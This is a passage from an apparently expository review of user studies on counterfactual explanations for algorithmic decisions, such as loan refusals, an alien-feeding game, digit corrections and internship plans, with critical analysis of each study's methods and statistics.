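The questionnaire results are less convincing. UFCE did better on four of the 16 questions that compared the two methods: whether players had learned from the suggestions, used them, felt confident in them and felt safe relying on them. Satisfaction with the suggestions didn't differ significantly, and none of the three groups trusted the system more than the others. Suffian and colleagues didn't correct for the number of questions. A standard correction for 16 comparisons would require a *p*-value below about 0.003, and the lowest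 was 0.009. The experiment could also have missed real differences. The researchers calculated a 65% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and that was before they excluded 16 players.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the user feedback in the paper's title, because DiCE also used the players' ranges. UFCE's advantage must come from something else, such as how it searches within the ranges, or from chance differences between the small groups. Testing the effect of feedback would require two groups that use the same method, with only one group able to set ranges.

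The ranges were also not personal in the way Ben's are, because the best diet for a Shub did not depend on the player's job or family. Suffian and colleagues chose an invented task, feeding aliens, so that no player could rely on prior knowledge. This makes the comparison between methods cleaner, but it removes the differences between people that personal weights and limits are meant to capture.

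### What happens when applicants rule things out

Budde and colleagues, whose user-specific version of the search excludes plan A for Ben, consider three ways to question applicants before generating a plan. Applicants can mark the features they can't change, rank the rest by difficulty, or give each one a difficulty score. The researchers then convert ranks or scores into weights. In simplified notation, a feature with rank *s* out of *n* gets the weight

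$$w=w_{\min}+(w_{\max}-w_{\min})\left(\frac{s-1}{n-1}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Suppose weights run from 1 to 7, and the applicant ranks loan amount as the easiest of four features to change and income as the second easiest. With γ = 1, their weights are 1 and 3, and plan B has the lower weighted total, as before, at 0.08 against 0.18 for plan A. With γ = 3, the income weight falls to 1.22 and plan A has the lower total, at 0.073 against 0.08, even though the applicant's ranking is the same. Rawal and Lakkaraju's proof implies that someone has to supply the information a ranking leaves out, and here the researcher does so by choosing γ.

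Budde and colleagues simulated the applicants' answers. When applicants could change fewer features, the researchers' exhaustive search often found no plan that was both valid and plausible. They also built iCARMA, a faster method that uses neural networks and treats plausibility as a goal instead of a strict requirement. On the same simulated loan data, iCARMA kept finding valid plans as the number of changeable features fell, but fewer of those plans were plausible.

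| Features each person can change | Valid plans | Plausible plans | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.9% | 88.6% | 0.069 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 68.9% | 0.073 |
| 2 | 99.1% | 48.1% | 0.090 |
| 1 | 83.6% | 25.8% | 0.076 |

A plan counts as plausible here if the resulting profile is at least as likely, given the data, as the applicant's current one. Cost is the unweighted size of the changes. On data from real credit applicants, with randomly chosen restrictions, the share of valid plans fell from 88% to 75% and the average cost decreased slightly.

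Rankings did less damage than outright exclusions, because the search could still use a feature the person dislikes when nothing else worked. With the exhaustive search, the share of people who got a valid plan stayed at 95.9%. The share whose plan included one of their least-preferred changes fell from 61% to 44% when the weights rose evenly with rank. With iCARMA, this share fell from 85% to 3%, but the proportion of plausible plans also fell, from 89% to 53%. If Ben could only rank income last, and not rule it out, he might still receive a plan to earn more, and a lender that collected only rankings would count that plan as a success.

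Some evidence from real users suggests that exclusions are also easier to provide. Budde and colleagues summarise a 2024 experiment by Koh, Kim and Jo, in which forbidding changes or setting ranges made people less frustrated, while assigning priorities took more mental effort. They also point to research in which people were more satisfied when they could express preferences, but didn't consistently react better to recommendations that followed those preferences. Being asked for preferences may itself make a process seem fairer. An experiment on personalized plans could therefore show higher satisfaction even if the plans were no easier to carry out, unless the comparison group also answered the questions.

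Restricting which features people can change can affect some groups more than others. Budde and colleagues let each simulated loan applicant change two features. Applicants with one profile were likely to be able to change their income and savings, and those with the other were likely to be able to change the amount and duration of the loan. Women already faced costlier and less plausible plans than men when everyone could change every feature. The gap widened when the researchers assigned the profiles at random, and widened further when they gave the income and savings profile to the top quarter of earners.

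The researchers also added a race label that had no effect on any other feature or on the lender's decision. They gave the income-and-savings profile to 90% of white applicants and 5% of non-white applicants. Cost and plausibility then differed between the racial groups, and non-white women fared worst. The researchers built this inequality into the simulation, so its size is not evidence about real applicants. But a fairness audit that assumed everyone could change the same features would have missed it.

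## What people and algorithms each count as a plausible counterfactual

Researchers usually want computed plausibility to reflect perceived plausibility, which is how believable a person finds a counterfactual. However, a counterfactual can score well by closely resembling the training data even if no applicant would find it believable.

Two experiments from 2022 seem to conflict on whether counterfactuals should resemble the data. In one, people correcting images that a program had misread changed more than most algorithms did and produced more typical examples of the right class. In the other, people playing a game with invented rules did better with the closest counterfactuals than with ones taken from the training data. But the participants had different tasks and different amounts of prior knowledge, and they were not asked how plausible a counterfactual was in either experiment. A small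 2025 study of bank customers came closer to measuring this, and found no sign that computed plausibility made explanations more sensible to them.

### Likely, similar or familiar

Psychologists and philosophers don't agree on what makes a counterfactual plausible. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) describes several views. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky considered a hypothetical event plausible if it is easy to imagine. The philosopher David Lewis held that plausible counterfactuals come from worlds that differ minimally from the real one, and later experiments found that people judge a counterfactual more plausible when it seems more similar to what happened. Louise Connell and Mark Keane emphasise how well a scenario fits what a person already knows.

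These meanings can lead to different advice. Suppose the refused loan applicant could get approval by earning $46,000, but the bank has few records of similar people with that income and many of approved homeowners who earn $52,000. Earning $46,000 is more plausible in Lewis's sense, while owning a home and earning $52,000 is closer to the data. An applicant who doesn't know what the bank's other customers are like can't tell which option is closer to the data.

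### People correcting digits and doodles

Most user studies show people machine-made explanations. Delaney and colleagues asked people to make their own, to compare the two kinds. They trained one neural network on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and another on doodles from QuickDraw, which people drew in 20 seconds. The doodles showed bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms or pizzas. The networks labelled 98.93% of the digits and 97.02% of the doodles in the test sets correctly. The researchers then picked 50 mislabelled digits and 30 mislabelled doodles at random.

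The participants were computer science students at University College Dublin. Forty-two worked on the digits, and five worked on the doodles in a pilot. Each student saw misread images with their wrong and right labels, such as a 5 that the program had taken for a 3, and used an on-screen pen and eraser to help the program label them correctly. Half of the digit group were told to make the smallest changes needed. Together the students produced 2,250 counterfactuals.

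Four algorithms generated counterfactuals for the same images. Min-Edit, from Wachter and colleagues, searches for the nearest input that changes the output. CEM-PN also keeps changes small, but penalises images that a network trained on real examples can't reconstruct well. VLK is Counterfactuals Guided by Prototypes, the method Liedeker and colleagues used for their 85 counterfactuals. Revise searches through the internal codes of a model that generates images, so its results can differ a lot from the original image.

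### Larger changes and more typical images

People changed the digits more than Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK did (*p* < 0.001 for each), measured by either the sum of the pixel differences (L1) or the straight-line distance (L2). Revise made larger changes than people by L1 and similar ones by L2. Students told to change as little as possible made smaller edits than the others, but still larger ones than the algorithms that minimise distance.

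The L2 figures probably understate how much individual students changed the images, because Delaney and colleagues averaged all the edited versions of each image before measuring them. If two people each turn ten white pixels black, in different places, each edit has an L1 distance of 10 and an L2 distance of √10, or 3.16. Their average has 20 grey pixels, each changed by 0.5, so L1 is still 10 but L2 falls to √(20 × 0.5²), or 2.24. Individual edits may therefore have been further from the originals than Revise's images by L2 as well.

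The researchers also measured how well each counterfactual represented the right class. Each cell in the table below gives the result for digits, then doodles, and higher values are better.

| Source of the counterfactuals | Model's confidence in the right class | Fit with nearby training images | Value as training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 0.62 / 0.34 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 42.7% / 41.3% |
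| CEM-PN | 0.59 / 0.19 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 43.2% / 41.5% |
| VLK | 0.66 / 0.31 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 49.3% / 45.9% |
| Revise | 0.33 / 0.16 | 0.32 / 0.12 | 45.8% / 49.4% |
| People | 0.94 / 0.71 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 50.1% / 56.0% |

The researchers measured confidence by running the network many times with random parts switched off and averaging the results. People's counterfactuals scored highest by a wide margin, though Min-Edit was bound to score low because it searches for images just past the point where the label changes.

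The value of counterfactuals as training examples is measured by the accuracy of a simple classifier that gives each test image the label of the most similar counterfactual. For the digits, the score is that accuracy as a percentage of the 75.57% achieved with 50 carefully chosen typical digits. People scored 50.1%, which means the classifier labelled about 38% of the test digits correctly using their counterfactuals, compared with 37% using VLK's. People's lead was larger for the doodles.

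The middle column compares the density of training images around the counterfactual with the density around its ten nearest neighbours. Of the three measures, this is the most similar to the usual score for computed plausibility, the distance to the nearest training examples. People came third on this measure for both sets of images, behind Revise and VLK. A benchmark that relied on it would therefore rank Revise above people, even though the network had little confidence in Revise's images and Revise found no counterfactual for many doodles. Whether people's counterfactuals are more representative than the machines', as Delaney and colleagues conclude, depends on the measure. On two further measures, people did best on the digits and Revise did best on the doodles.

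The evidence on prototypes, which are typical examples of a class, is more consistent. An algorithm called MMD-Critic selected a few real images that together resembled the whole class. The researchers then compared each counterfactual *a* with a prototype *b*:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{\nabla_\theta\ell(a)\cdot\nabla_\theta\ell(b)}{\lVert\nabla_\theta\ell(a)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\ell(b)\rVert}$$

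Here ∇ℓ(*a*) is the gradient of the network's error on image *a*, which determines how training on that image would adjust the weights θ. The similarity is 1 if training on the two images would push the weights in the same direction, and 0 if the directions are unrelated. On both image sets, people's counterfactuals were more similar to the prototypes of the right class than any algorithm's.

The network misclassified one doodle of a helicopter as a mushroom. People added rotor blades. The algorithm Revise failed, and the other algorithms altered a few pixels so slightly that a viewer would not notice. Rotor blades take many pixels but are only one new part. Delaney and colleagues suggest that people also look for small differences, but measure them in meaningful parts instead of pixels.

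There is good reason to distrust pixel distances. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) doesn't report them, on the grounds that an edit made of many faint changes scores well but doesn't inform the user. The problem is less severe for loan applications, where each feature, such as income, means something to the applicant.

### Human drawings as a standard

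Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted evaluations to include explanations written by people as a baseline, and the students' drawings are one such baseline. Researchers can apply any metric to the drawings and see whether they score better than a machine's explanations. But these drawings may be a poor guide to what people want from other explanations.

The students knew what each image really showed. If a friend mistakes your 5 for a 3, you write a clearer 5 rather than look for the smallest change that would correct the mistake. A refused loan applicant, by contrast, wants to get the money with as little trouble as possible and has no reason to become a typical borrower. Delaney and colleagues added an analysis of "explanation goals" to a later version of the paper to account for the difference between people and machines.

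The algorithms could also check the network's output as they searched, while the procedure for the students included no such feedback. Someone who doesn't know how much change is enough will sensibly draw more than necessary, even when trying to draw little. Showing students the network's label after every stroke would reveal whether they stop when the label changes or continue until the image looks right.

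The experiment shows what counterfactuals people make, but nobody rated the results, so it doesn't support Delaney and colleagues' claim that people "actually prefer" counterfactuals based on prototypes. People might find a smaller edit by a machine just as believable. Averaging may also have made the images people created look more typical than they were, because individual quirks tend to cancel out.

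Delaney and colleagues summarise experiments in which Förster and colleagues asked people to rate counterfactuals for typicality, realism and suitability. Förster's group's own method scored higher than Wachter and colleagues' on all three. This is more direct evidence that the nearest counterfactual is not always the most believable one.

### Learning an alien diet

Kuhl and colleagues created the alien-feeding game that Suffian and colleagues later adapted. In the original version, each player started with ten aliens and fed them for 12 rounds, choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants. A model turned each choice into a growth factor between 0 and 2, which multiplied the number of aliens. After every second round, players saw their last two choices and what they could have chosen to get a better result.

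One group received the closest counterfactuals, and the other received counterfactuals that had to appear in the model's training data. Kuhl and colleagues expected the second group to do better, because repeatedly seeing real examples should help players understand the data. They recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded those who rushed, failed attention checks or repeated the same answers. This left 40 players in the closest group and 34 in the training-data group.

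The closest group did better. The average pack grew in both groups, but their learning curves diverged over time (*p* = 0.017). The difference was significant only in the last two rounds, at 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.10 in round 12. Over the whole game, the groups didn't differ significantly (*p* = 0.112).

Players may have learned something useful before the gap appeared in round 11, because pack size compounds and a small advantage takes time to show. If two players start with 10 aliens, and one pack grows by 20% a round and the other by 10%, they have 12 and 11 aliens after one round but about 89 and 31 after 12 rounds. Compounding also lets a few very successful players raise a group's average a lot, and the groups were fairly small. Kuhl and colleagues call for larger studies to confirm the result.

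After the game, players identified the plants that mattered and rated the feedback. Higher ratings in the table mean stronger agreement.

| Measure | Closest | From training data |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments about relevant plants, out of 5 | 2.85 | 3.21 |
| Correct judgments about irrelevant plants, out of 5 | 3.13 | 3.18 |
| The feedback helped to increase the pack | 3.70 | 3.64 |
| I could make use of the feedback | 3.78 | 3.61 |
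| The feedback would help others | 3.75 | 3.65 |
| I understood the feedback | 3.98 | 4.12 |

None of these differences was significant, and both groups took about as long to choose. The players who grew larger packs did not report a better experience and were no better at explaining the diet. For relevant plants, the training-data group made significantly more correct judgments than the 2.5 expected from guessing, but the closest group did not. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, but players in the closest group may have learned how to improve a diet without learning the rule behind it.

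Delaney and colleagues cite this experiment as finding no evidence that people could distinguish the two kinds of counterfactual. Their summary matches the survey but omits the difference in pack sizes.

### Why the closest suggestions may have helped

The pack grew faster with more leaves of plant 2, but only if the player also chose one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 had no effect. Suppose a player has chosen plenty of plant 2, no plant 4 and one leaf of plant 5. The closest counterfactual might add a single leaf of plant 4, showing the player what was missing. If that diet isn't in the training data, a counterfactual chosen for plausibility might also change plants 1 and 3, and the player couldn't tell which change made the difference.

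Kuhl and colleagues similarly suggest that larger differences may take more mental effort to process, and that a near miss may motivate people to improve. They also suggest that players found the closest counterfactuals more plausible, meaning more similar to their own actions. This could be true, but the survey had no question about it.

The training data were also an unusual test of plausibility. Kuhl and colleagues began with a dataset that contained every combination of leaves 100 times, and trained the model on a sample of 10,922 rows, which could include at most a third of the 32,768 combinations. They left these gaps deliberately to ensure that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. If they sampled at random, the diets missing from the data were no less typical than the diets in it.

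Gaps in a bank's records are more informative than gaps in the game's training data. If no customer has a very low income and very large savings, that is probably because few such people exist, and advice to become one would be strange. In the game, limiting counterfactuals to the training data made them longer without making them more realistic. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about the drawbacks of extra changes, but little evidence about whether realistic counterfactuals are worth those drawbacks.

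### Making an explanation and learning from one

Someone correcting a drawing can change everything at once, because the aim is a recognisable 5. Changing one thing at a time is more useful for discovering a rule, since a completely redrawn 5 would reveal little about which stroke caused the network's mistake.

The participants' knowledge also differed. The students had seen many 5s and knew what a helicopter needs, so they could use typical examples as a guide. The players had never fed a Shub, so they could not recognise a typical diet. A counterfactual that resembles the data can be more believable for that reason only to someone who has some idea of what the data look like.

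Both experiments are evidence against using closeness to the data as a general proxy for perceived plausibility. In the drawing experiment, people who knew the subject well made images that scored lower than Revise's on fit with nearby training images. In the game, players given counterfactuals from the training data reported no benefit and had smaller packs. But the drawings do support the narrower idea that people who know a class well make counterfactuals resembling its typical members.

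The experiments differed in too many ways to show whether the task or the participants' knowledge mattered more. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* describes a design that could help. Participants see an AI system's decisions with explanations, in either a familiar or an unfamiliar domain, and then predict its decisions in new cases. Giving some of them the closest counterfactuals and others the most typical ones would show whether people with more knowledge benefit more from typical examples.

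Algorithms can also aim for something between the two. Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, treat the original and the counterfactual as a pair drawn from the same data, with a setting α between 0 and 1 for how similar they should be. If the data are normally distributed with average μ, the expected counterfactual, before the search takes the desired decision into account, is

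$$\mathbb{E}[x'\mid x]=\mu+\alpha\,(x-\mu)$$

If the average income is $60,000 and the applicant earns $40,000, the counterfactual income is $44,000 with an α of 0.8 and $56,000 with an α of 0.2. A higher α keeps the counterfactual closer to the applicant and further from the average customer. The 2022 experiments suggest that the best α depends on what the recipient knows and wants to do.

### Bank customers and eye specialists

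Černý, Němeček and colleagues (2025), in *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations*, tested computed plausibility on people who knew the data well because it came from their own card payments. The company Dateio recommends cashback offers to bank customers based on where they have shopped. Each explanation listed shops that, if removed from the customer's history, would have made the recommended shop rank lower. Twenty people each judged the explanations for about 10 to 20 recommendations, on a scale from 1 (makes no sense) to 6 (makes perfect sense). This rating is much closer to perceived plausibility than anything in the alien game's survey.

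The researchers compared five versions of their method. Three used a model that estimates how likely a shopping history is, based on the shops' categories or on more detailed tags. The versions also differed in whether the recommended shop had to fall by five places or only had to get a lower score.

| Requirement | Likelihood model | Average number of shops listed |
|---|---|---|
| Fall of five places | none | 4.0 |
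| Fall of five places | tags | 4.4 |
| Lower score | none | 3.0 |
| Lower score | categories | 3.4 |
| Lower score | tags | 3.5 |

All five versions averaged more than 4 out of 6. When a lower score was enough, people rated the version without a likelihood model better than the versions with one (*p* = 0.009 for categories and 0.006 for tags, after correction for multiple comparisons). When the shop had to fall by five places, the likelihood model made no significant difference.

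List length may explain part of this. The best-rated version listed the fewest shops, and people said short lists were clearer. It was also rated higher than the version that required a fall of five places and had no likelihood model (*p* = 0.022), so something other than computed plausibility affected the ratings. Length can't be the only factor, because some long lists were rated highly when they captured a person's shopping habits. With 20 participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit from the likelihood model, but its results give no reason to expect one.

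Participants also appreciated explanations that connected seemingly unrelated shops in the same area. Someone who knows the area can see why a bakery and a hardware shop belong together, but categories and tags don't directly represent location. People can therefore judge plausibility from facts that aren't in the likelihood model. Liedeker and colleagues, who asked about plausibility directly, also found only weak and inconsistent links between computed metrics and ratings.

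Resemblance to real examples matters more when experts look at images. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, generated counterfactual pictures of the retina, such as how a healthy eye would look with diabetic damage. Their method partly covers the original picture with noise, then removes it step by step. At each step, a model trained on retinal images keeps the picture realistic, a classifier pushes it towards the disease, and a penalty on distance keeps it close to the original. Earlier methods that made sparse changes could produce anatomically implausible images, such as a supposedly healthy eye with unnatural blood vessels covering the damage.

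Ophthalmologists and AI researchers then tried to pick out the generated picture from among real ones. They couldn't do so reliably with colour photographs of the retina, but did better than chance with OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section. This test doesn't depend on a rating scale or a definition of closeness to the data, but a real photograph of another patient's eye would also pass it. To test whether a picture is a plausible counterfactual, researchers would also have to ask specialists whether it could show the same patient's eye.

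## Explanations people prefer and explanations that help them

Asking people to rate explanations avoids the main weakness of computed metrics, but people may prefer explanations that help them less. In each of three experiments by Upadhyay and colleagues, about three-quarters of participants preferred the alternative explanation to reason codes, which are plain lists of the features that counted most in a decision. But when the best plan depended on something the algorithm didn't know, participants got applicants accepted sooner with reason codes than with counterfactuals.

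Ratings and results sometimes agree. In a 2024 experiment on loan decisions, the explanations that people understood better also got higher ratings. But a researcher who collects only ratings can't tell whether they agree with results.

### A timetable the algorithm didn't know about

Upadhyay and colleagues recruited people through Prolific to act as career counsellors for college students whose internship applications had failed. Each student's résumé showed zero to five stars in each of four skills. A letter from the hiring manager explained the rejection, and the participant then chose up to four courses for the student to take before reapplying. Each course added one star to one skill.

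A good plan had to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible. Participants read that the students were struggling to pay rent and might have to drop out if they lost their homes. Participants earned a bonus of 5 cents for a plan that succeeded in two semesters, 1 cent for one that succeeded in three, and nothing for one that failed.

The timetable covered three semesters, and most skills had courses in only some of them. The model that accepted or rejected applications used only the star ratings, so the explanations did not reflect the timetable. Like Ben's caring duties, the timetable affected which plan was best but did not appear in the record. Barocas and colleagues had described this problem in theory, and the experiment tested how much it matters.

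Seven combinations of courses would lead to acceptance. With an aligned timetable, all seven, including the one in the counterfactual, fitted into two semesters. With a misaligned timetable, only one of the seven did, and the counterfactual's courses took three semesters. The misaligned timetable also had no first-semester course for the most important skill, so participants with reason codes couldn't start at the top of the list.

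### Four ways to explain a rejection

The experiments used four types of explanation:

- **One counterfactual** showed the star ratings of a résumé that would have succeeded. It was the accepted résumé nearest to the student's own.
- **Two counterfactuals** showed that résumé beside another successful one.
- **Reason codes** listed the three most important skills in order.
- **Feature attributions** showed the importance of all four skills as bars of different lengths.

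The model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each rating by a fixed weight and accepts an application if the total is high enough. With the skills numbered from most to least important, the total was

$$\text{score}=0.8\,s_1+0.5\,s_2+0.3\,s_3+0.2\,s_4$$

One star in the top skill was worth as much as one star in each of the next two, because 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. A student who couldn't take a course in the top skill in time could take one in each of the next two instead, if the four-course limit allowed. Reason codes help people find such swaps by showing which other skills count, although they don't show how much. A single counterfactual gives one combination that works but doesn't show which skills could replace others.

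### Faster plans with reason codes

Each experiment compared reason codes with one of the other three types. Every participant used both types, with three tasks for each combination of explanation and timetable. Upadhyay and colleagues analysed results from 100 people in each of the first two experiments and 102 in the third, after excluding those who failed an attention check. The third experiment added a semi-aligned timetable, on which a student could finish the courses from one counterfactual in two semesters but needed three to finish those from the other.

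| Experiment | Explanation | Accepted | Semesters, aligned | Semesters, semi-aligned | Semesters, misaligned | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | – | 2.90 | 74% |
| 1 | reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | – | 2.47 | 26% |
| 2 | feature attributions | 81.0% | 2.09 | – | 2.62 | 76% |
| 2 | reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | – | 2.52 | 24% |
| 3 | two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.13 | 2.95 | 75% |
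| 3 | reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.34 | 2.36 | 25% |

The figures for semesters count only successful plans. To measure the size of each difference, Upadhyay and colleagues used

$$r=\frac{|Z|}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where *Z* comes from a test that compares each participant's results with the two explanations, and *N* is the number of participants who had results for both. By convention, 0.1 is a small effect, 0.3 a medium one and 0.5 a large one.

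In the first experiment, Upadhyay and colleagues expected the counterfactual to produce more acceptances because it specifies exactly what would work. The difference in acceptances was negligible (*r* = 0.06, *p* = 0.57). With misaligned timetables, however, reason codes led to much faster plans (*r* = 0.61). Every successful plan took either two or three semesters, so the reason-code average of 2.47 means that about 53% took two, compared with 10% for the counterfactual. With aligned timetables, the counterfactual led to slightly faster plans (*r* = 0.38).

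Which explanation is faster overall depends on how often timetables are misaligned. The counterfactual was 0.08 semesters faster when they were aligned and 0.43 semesters slower when they weren't, so it would be faster on average only if fewer than about 16% of students had a misaligned timetable. Upadhyay and colleagues consider misalignment the more realistic case, since no algorithm can record everything that matters to a person. But an unrecorded circumstance doesn't always make the advice bad. Ana's need for a more expensive van is missing from the bank's data, but she can still follow plan A.

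The second experiment tested whether the extra detail in feature attributions would improve on reason codes. Acceptance rates were about the same, and plans were slightly slower when timetables were misaligned (*r* = 0.27, *p* = 0.01). The bars seem to have drawn attention to the top skill, which students could only study late. One participant wrote that astronomy was "almost double the importance of the others so I took 2". The slowdown was significant only among people who scored high on a short questionnaire about enjoying mental effort. They may have studied the bars more closely.

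### When a successful plan looks like the only plan

Participants knew the timetable and the deadline, but most of those given a counterfactual chose nearly the same courses it listed. Those given reason codes mentioned time more often when describing their choices, and many turned to the second skill on the list when the first would have meant waiting until summer.

A counterfactual describes changes that are sufficient for acceptance, but some people seem to have treated those changes as necessary. In the third experiment, one participant given two counterfactuals and a misaligned timetable concluded that the student would risk eviction "no matter what". But a two-semester plan did exist, and participants given reason codes often found one.

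Upadhyay and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance on the algorithm's advice. Participants may instead have been cautious, because the counterfactual was certain to work, while any other plan might fail and earn nothing. But the bonus for a two-semester plan was five times as large, so a participant who wanted to earn more should have tried a faster plan if it had better than a one-in-five chance of success.

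### More acceptances or earlier ones

Showing participants two counterfactuals instead of one raised acceptance to 88.1%, compared with 72.3% with reason codes (*r* = 0.51), and the advantage held for all three timetables. When one of the two counterfactuals fitted the timetable, participants usually found it, and their plans were faster than with reason codes (*r* = 0.44), but their plans were much slower when neither fitted (*r* = 0.75).

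When timetables were misaligned, neither explanation was better on both measures. If acceptance rates in these cases were close to the overall rates, about 88 of 100 applications with two counterfactuals would succeed, but only 4 of them within two semesters. With reason codes, about 72 would succeed, 46 of them within two semesters.

Which result is better depends on the cost of waiting. If *v* is the value of acceptance after three semesters, as a fraction of its value after two, the explanations are equally good when

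$$4+84v=46+26v$$

which gives *v* ≈ 0.72. Two counterfactuals are better for a student who can afford to wait, and reason codes are better for one who would lose more than about a quarter of the benefit. Upadhyay and colleagues give priority to speed because of the threat of eviction. That is reasonable for these students, but someone applying for a loan to renovate a kitchen might care more about getting approved at all.

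Which counterfactuals a user sees also matters. Two plans that both depend on the same summer course give a student little real choice, even if their star ratings differ a lot.

### Asking for a preference without the timetable

Participants who preferred counterfactuals liked that they give exact numbers and found that they made choosing courses easier. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that reason codes are less popular because they take more thought. A minority saw the drawback of exact numbers, including one who described counterfactuals as "more misleading" and another who felt that reason codes read more like advice and left them a choice.

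The way the researchers asked the question probably favoured the counterfactuals. Participants first learned how many of their plans had succeeded and how much they had earned in total, but these totals didn't show which explanation had worked better. They then chose between the two formats for a new rejected résumé, with no timetable on the screen. The counterfactual had caused trouble because of the timetable, so participants couldn't see that problem when they chose.

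A better test would show people how well they did with each explanation before asking which they would want for the next student. If they still chose the counterfactual, they might care more about certainty or ease than about speed. If they switched, they had preferred it only because they didn't know what had helped them.

The preference itself was strong, but the published effect sizes for it are wrong. They are given as *r* values from 3.39 to 3.68, and *r* can't exceed 1. They match the reported *Z* values divided by √2 instead of by the square root of the number of participants. With the correct divisor, the effects are about 0.5.

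### Planning for someone else

The participants had not applied for an internship and were not facing eviction. A student who had to leave their home by spring would probably notice a summer course, so they might depart from a bad counterfactual more readily than a paid volunteer. But the student would also lose more from a second rejection, which is a reason to copy the plan that is sure to work.

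The task was also simpler than most real ones. All the relevant circumstances were in one small table, whereas a loan applicant has to think of their own constraints and work out how those affect a plan. Upadhyay and colleagues argue that extra complexity would make counterfactuals fail more often. Added complexity could also make reason codes less useful. In a logistic regression, a star in a given skill always adds the same amount to the score, so one ranking is accurate for every applicant. In a neural network, the value of a change can depend on all the other features, so a short list would be less reliable.

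The experiments are therefore good evidence that a counterfactual can lead people to a worse plan than a simple list does, but weak evidence about how often this would happen to real applicants. Summarising the wider research, Budde and colleagues write that people generally perceive counterfactuals as more actionable than lists of important features, but that a counterfactual that doesn't fit the user's needs may be worse than such a list.

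### Predicting a drink-driving app

People can also prefer one explanation to another even when the two teach them about the same amount. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 people to predict the decisions of SafeLimit, a simulated app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app based its decisions on units of alcohol, weight, duration of drinking, gender, and whether the person's stomach was full or empty.

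Participants first made 40 predictions. After each, they saw the correct answer with one of three kinds of text. The counterfactual group might read that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5. The causal group would read that he was over the limit because he drank 5 units, and the control group would read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then made 40 more predictions without feedback and rated their satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the app. The table gives accuracy over both phases and total ratings on a scale from 8 to 40.

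| Group | People | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 43 | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 43 | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group made more correct predictions than the control group (*p* = 0.003), but the difference was fewer than four correct answers out of 80. The causal group's accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of either other group. But satisfaction and trust were much higher for counterfactuals than for causal explanations, by 0.76 and 0.88 standard deviations.

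The causal group was slightly more accurate than the control group, although a researcher looking only at satisfaction might conclude that a causal explanation is worse than none. Warren and colleagues suggest that people disliked the causal explanations because these explanations only repeated a fact from the table, while a counterfactual added a new value.

Counterfactuals had the highest accuracy as well as the highest ratings. Their lead in accuracy over causal explanations was about a quarter of a standard deviation, too small to detect reliably with groups of this size. *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment and two later ones with 136 and 211 people, concludes that counterfactuals slightly improve on causal explanations. The evidence therefore suggests that counterfactuals have a small but real advantage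 and that the ratings exaggerated it.

The benefit may also depend on the task. Upadhyay and colleagues describe a follow-up with the same design in which people made their own decisions instead of predicting the app's. In that study, counterfactuals did lead to more accurate decisions than causal explanations.

Warren and colleagues also found that some features were easier to learn about than others. In the second phase, people predicted more accurately when they had to consider gender or stomach fullness than weight or duration. Gender and stomach fullness are categories with two values each, while weight and duration took dozens of values. The pattern was similar in all three groups, including the one that received no explanations, so it is better evidence about which features people find easy to reason with, although the paper presents it as a finding about explanations.

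Computed metrics don't reflect this difference. The common proximity metric counts a change of category as equal to a numerical feature moving across its full range in the data. A search that minimises distance therefore tends to avoid changes of category, which people may find easiest to follow.

### Ranges instead of exact values

In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that the explanations people rated higher also led to better results. They gave 252 people one of two types of explanation for rejected loan applications. A point-based counterfactual gives an exact value for each feature, such as an income of $854. A region-based counterfactual gives a range, such as $412 to $1,013, and guarantees that the model will approve any application with every feature inside its range.

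Each type came as a table, a sentence, or a set of number lines, and each participant saw only one of the six combinations. Participants answered 12 questions of three kinds: which change was most likely to get an application approved, whether the model would approve a new application, and which feature of an approved application was most likely to cause a rejection if it changed slightly. The last kind matters to applicants waiting for a decision, because their savings or income may fluctuate.

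| Measure | Exact values | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 12 | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 25 | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| Confident predictions, out of 4 | 1.31 | 2.17 |

All three differences were large and highly significant. People given ranges were also more satisfied and trusted the model's decisions more. The format had no clear effect on understanding, but people given number lines finished the questions in 6.0 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 minutes for people given sentences.

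Participants' descriptions of their reasoning help explain the gap. Of the 125 people given exact values, 45 judged a new application by how close it was to the counterfactual. This can fail because the model may reject a nearby application and approve a more distant one. Of the 127 people given ranges, 59 checked whether the new values fell within them, and only 14 relied on distance.

The questions favored the ranges, however. Participants could see the explanation while they answered, and a range often let them look up the answer. Someone with an exact value had to guess what would happen on either side of it. So the experiment shows that ranges give people more usable information, which is valuable to an applicant, but it doesn't show that people learned more about the model in general. Warren and colleagues used a harder test, in which participants had no explanations in the second phase.

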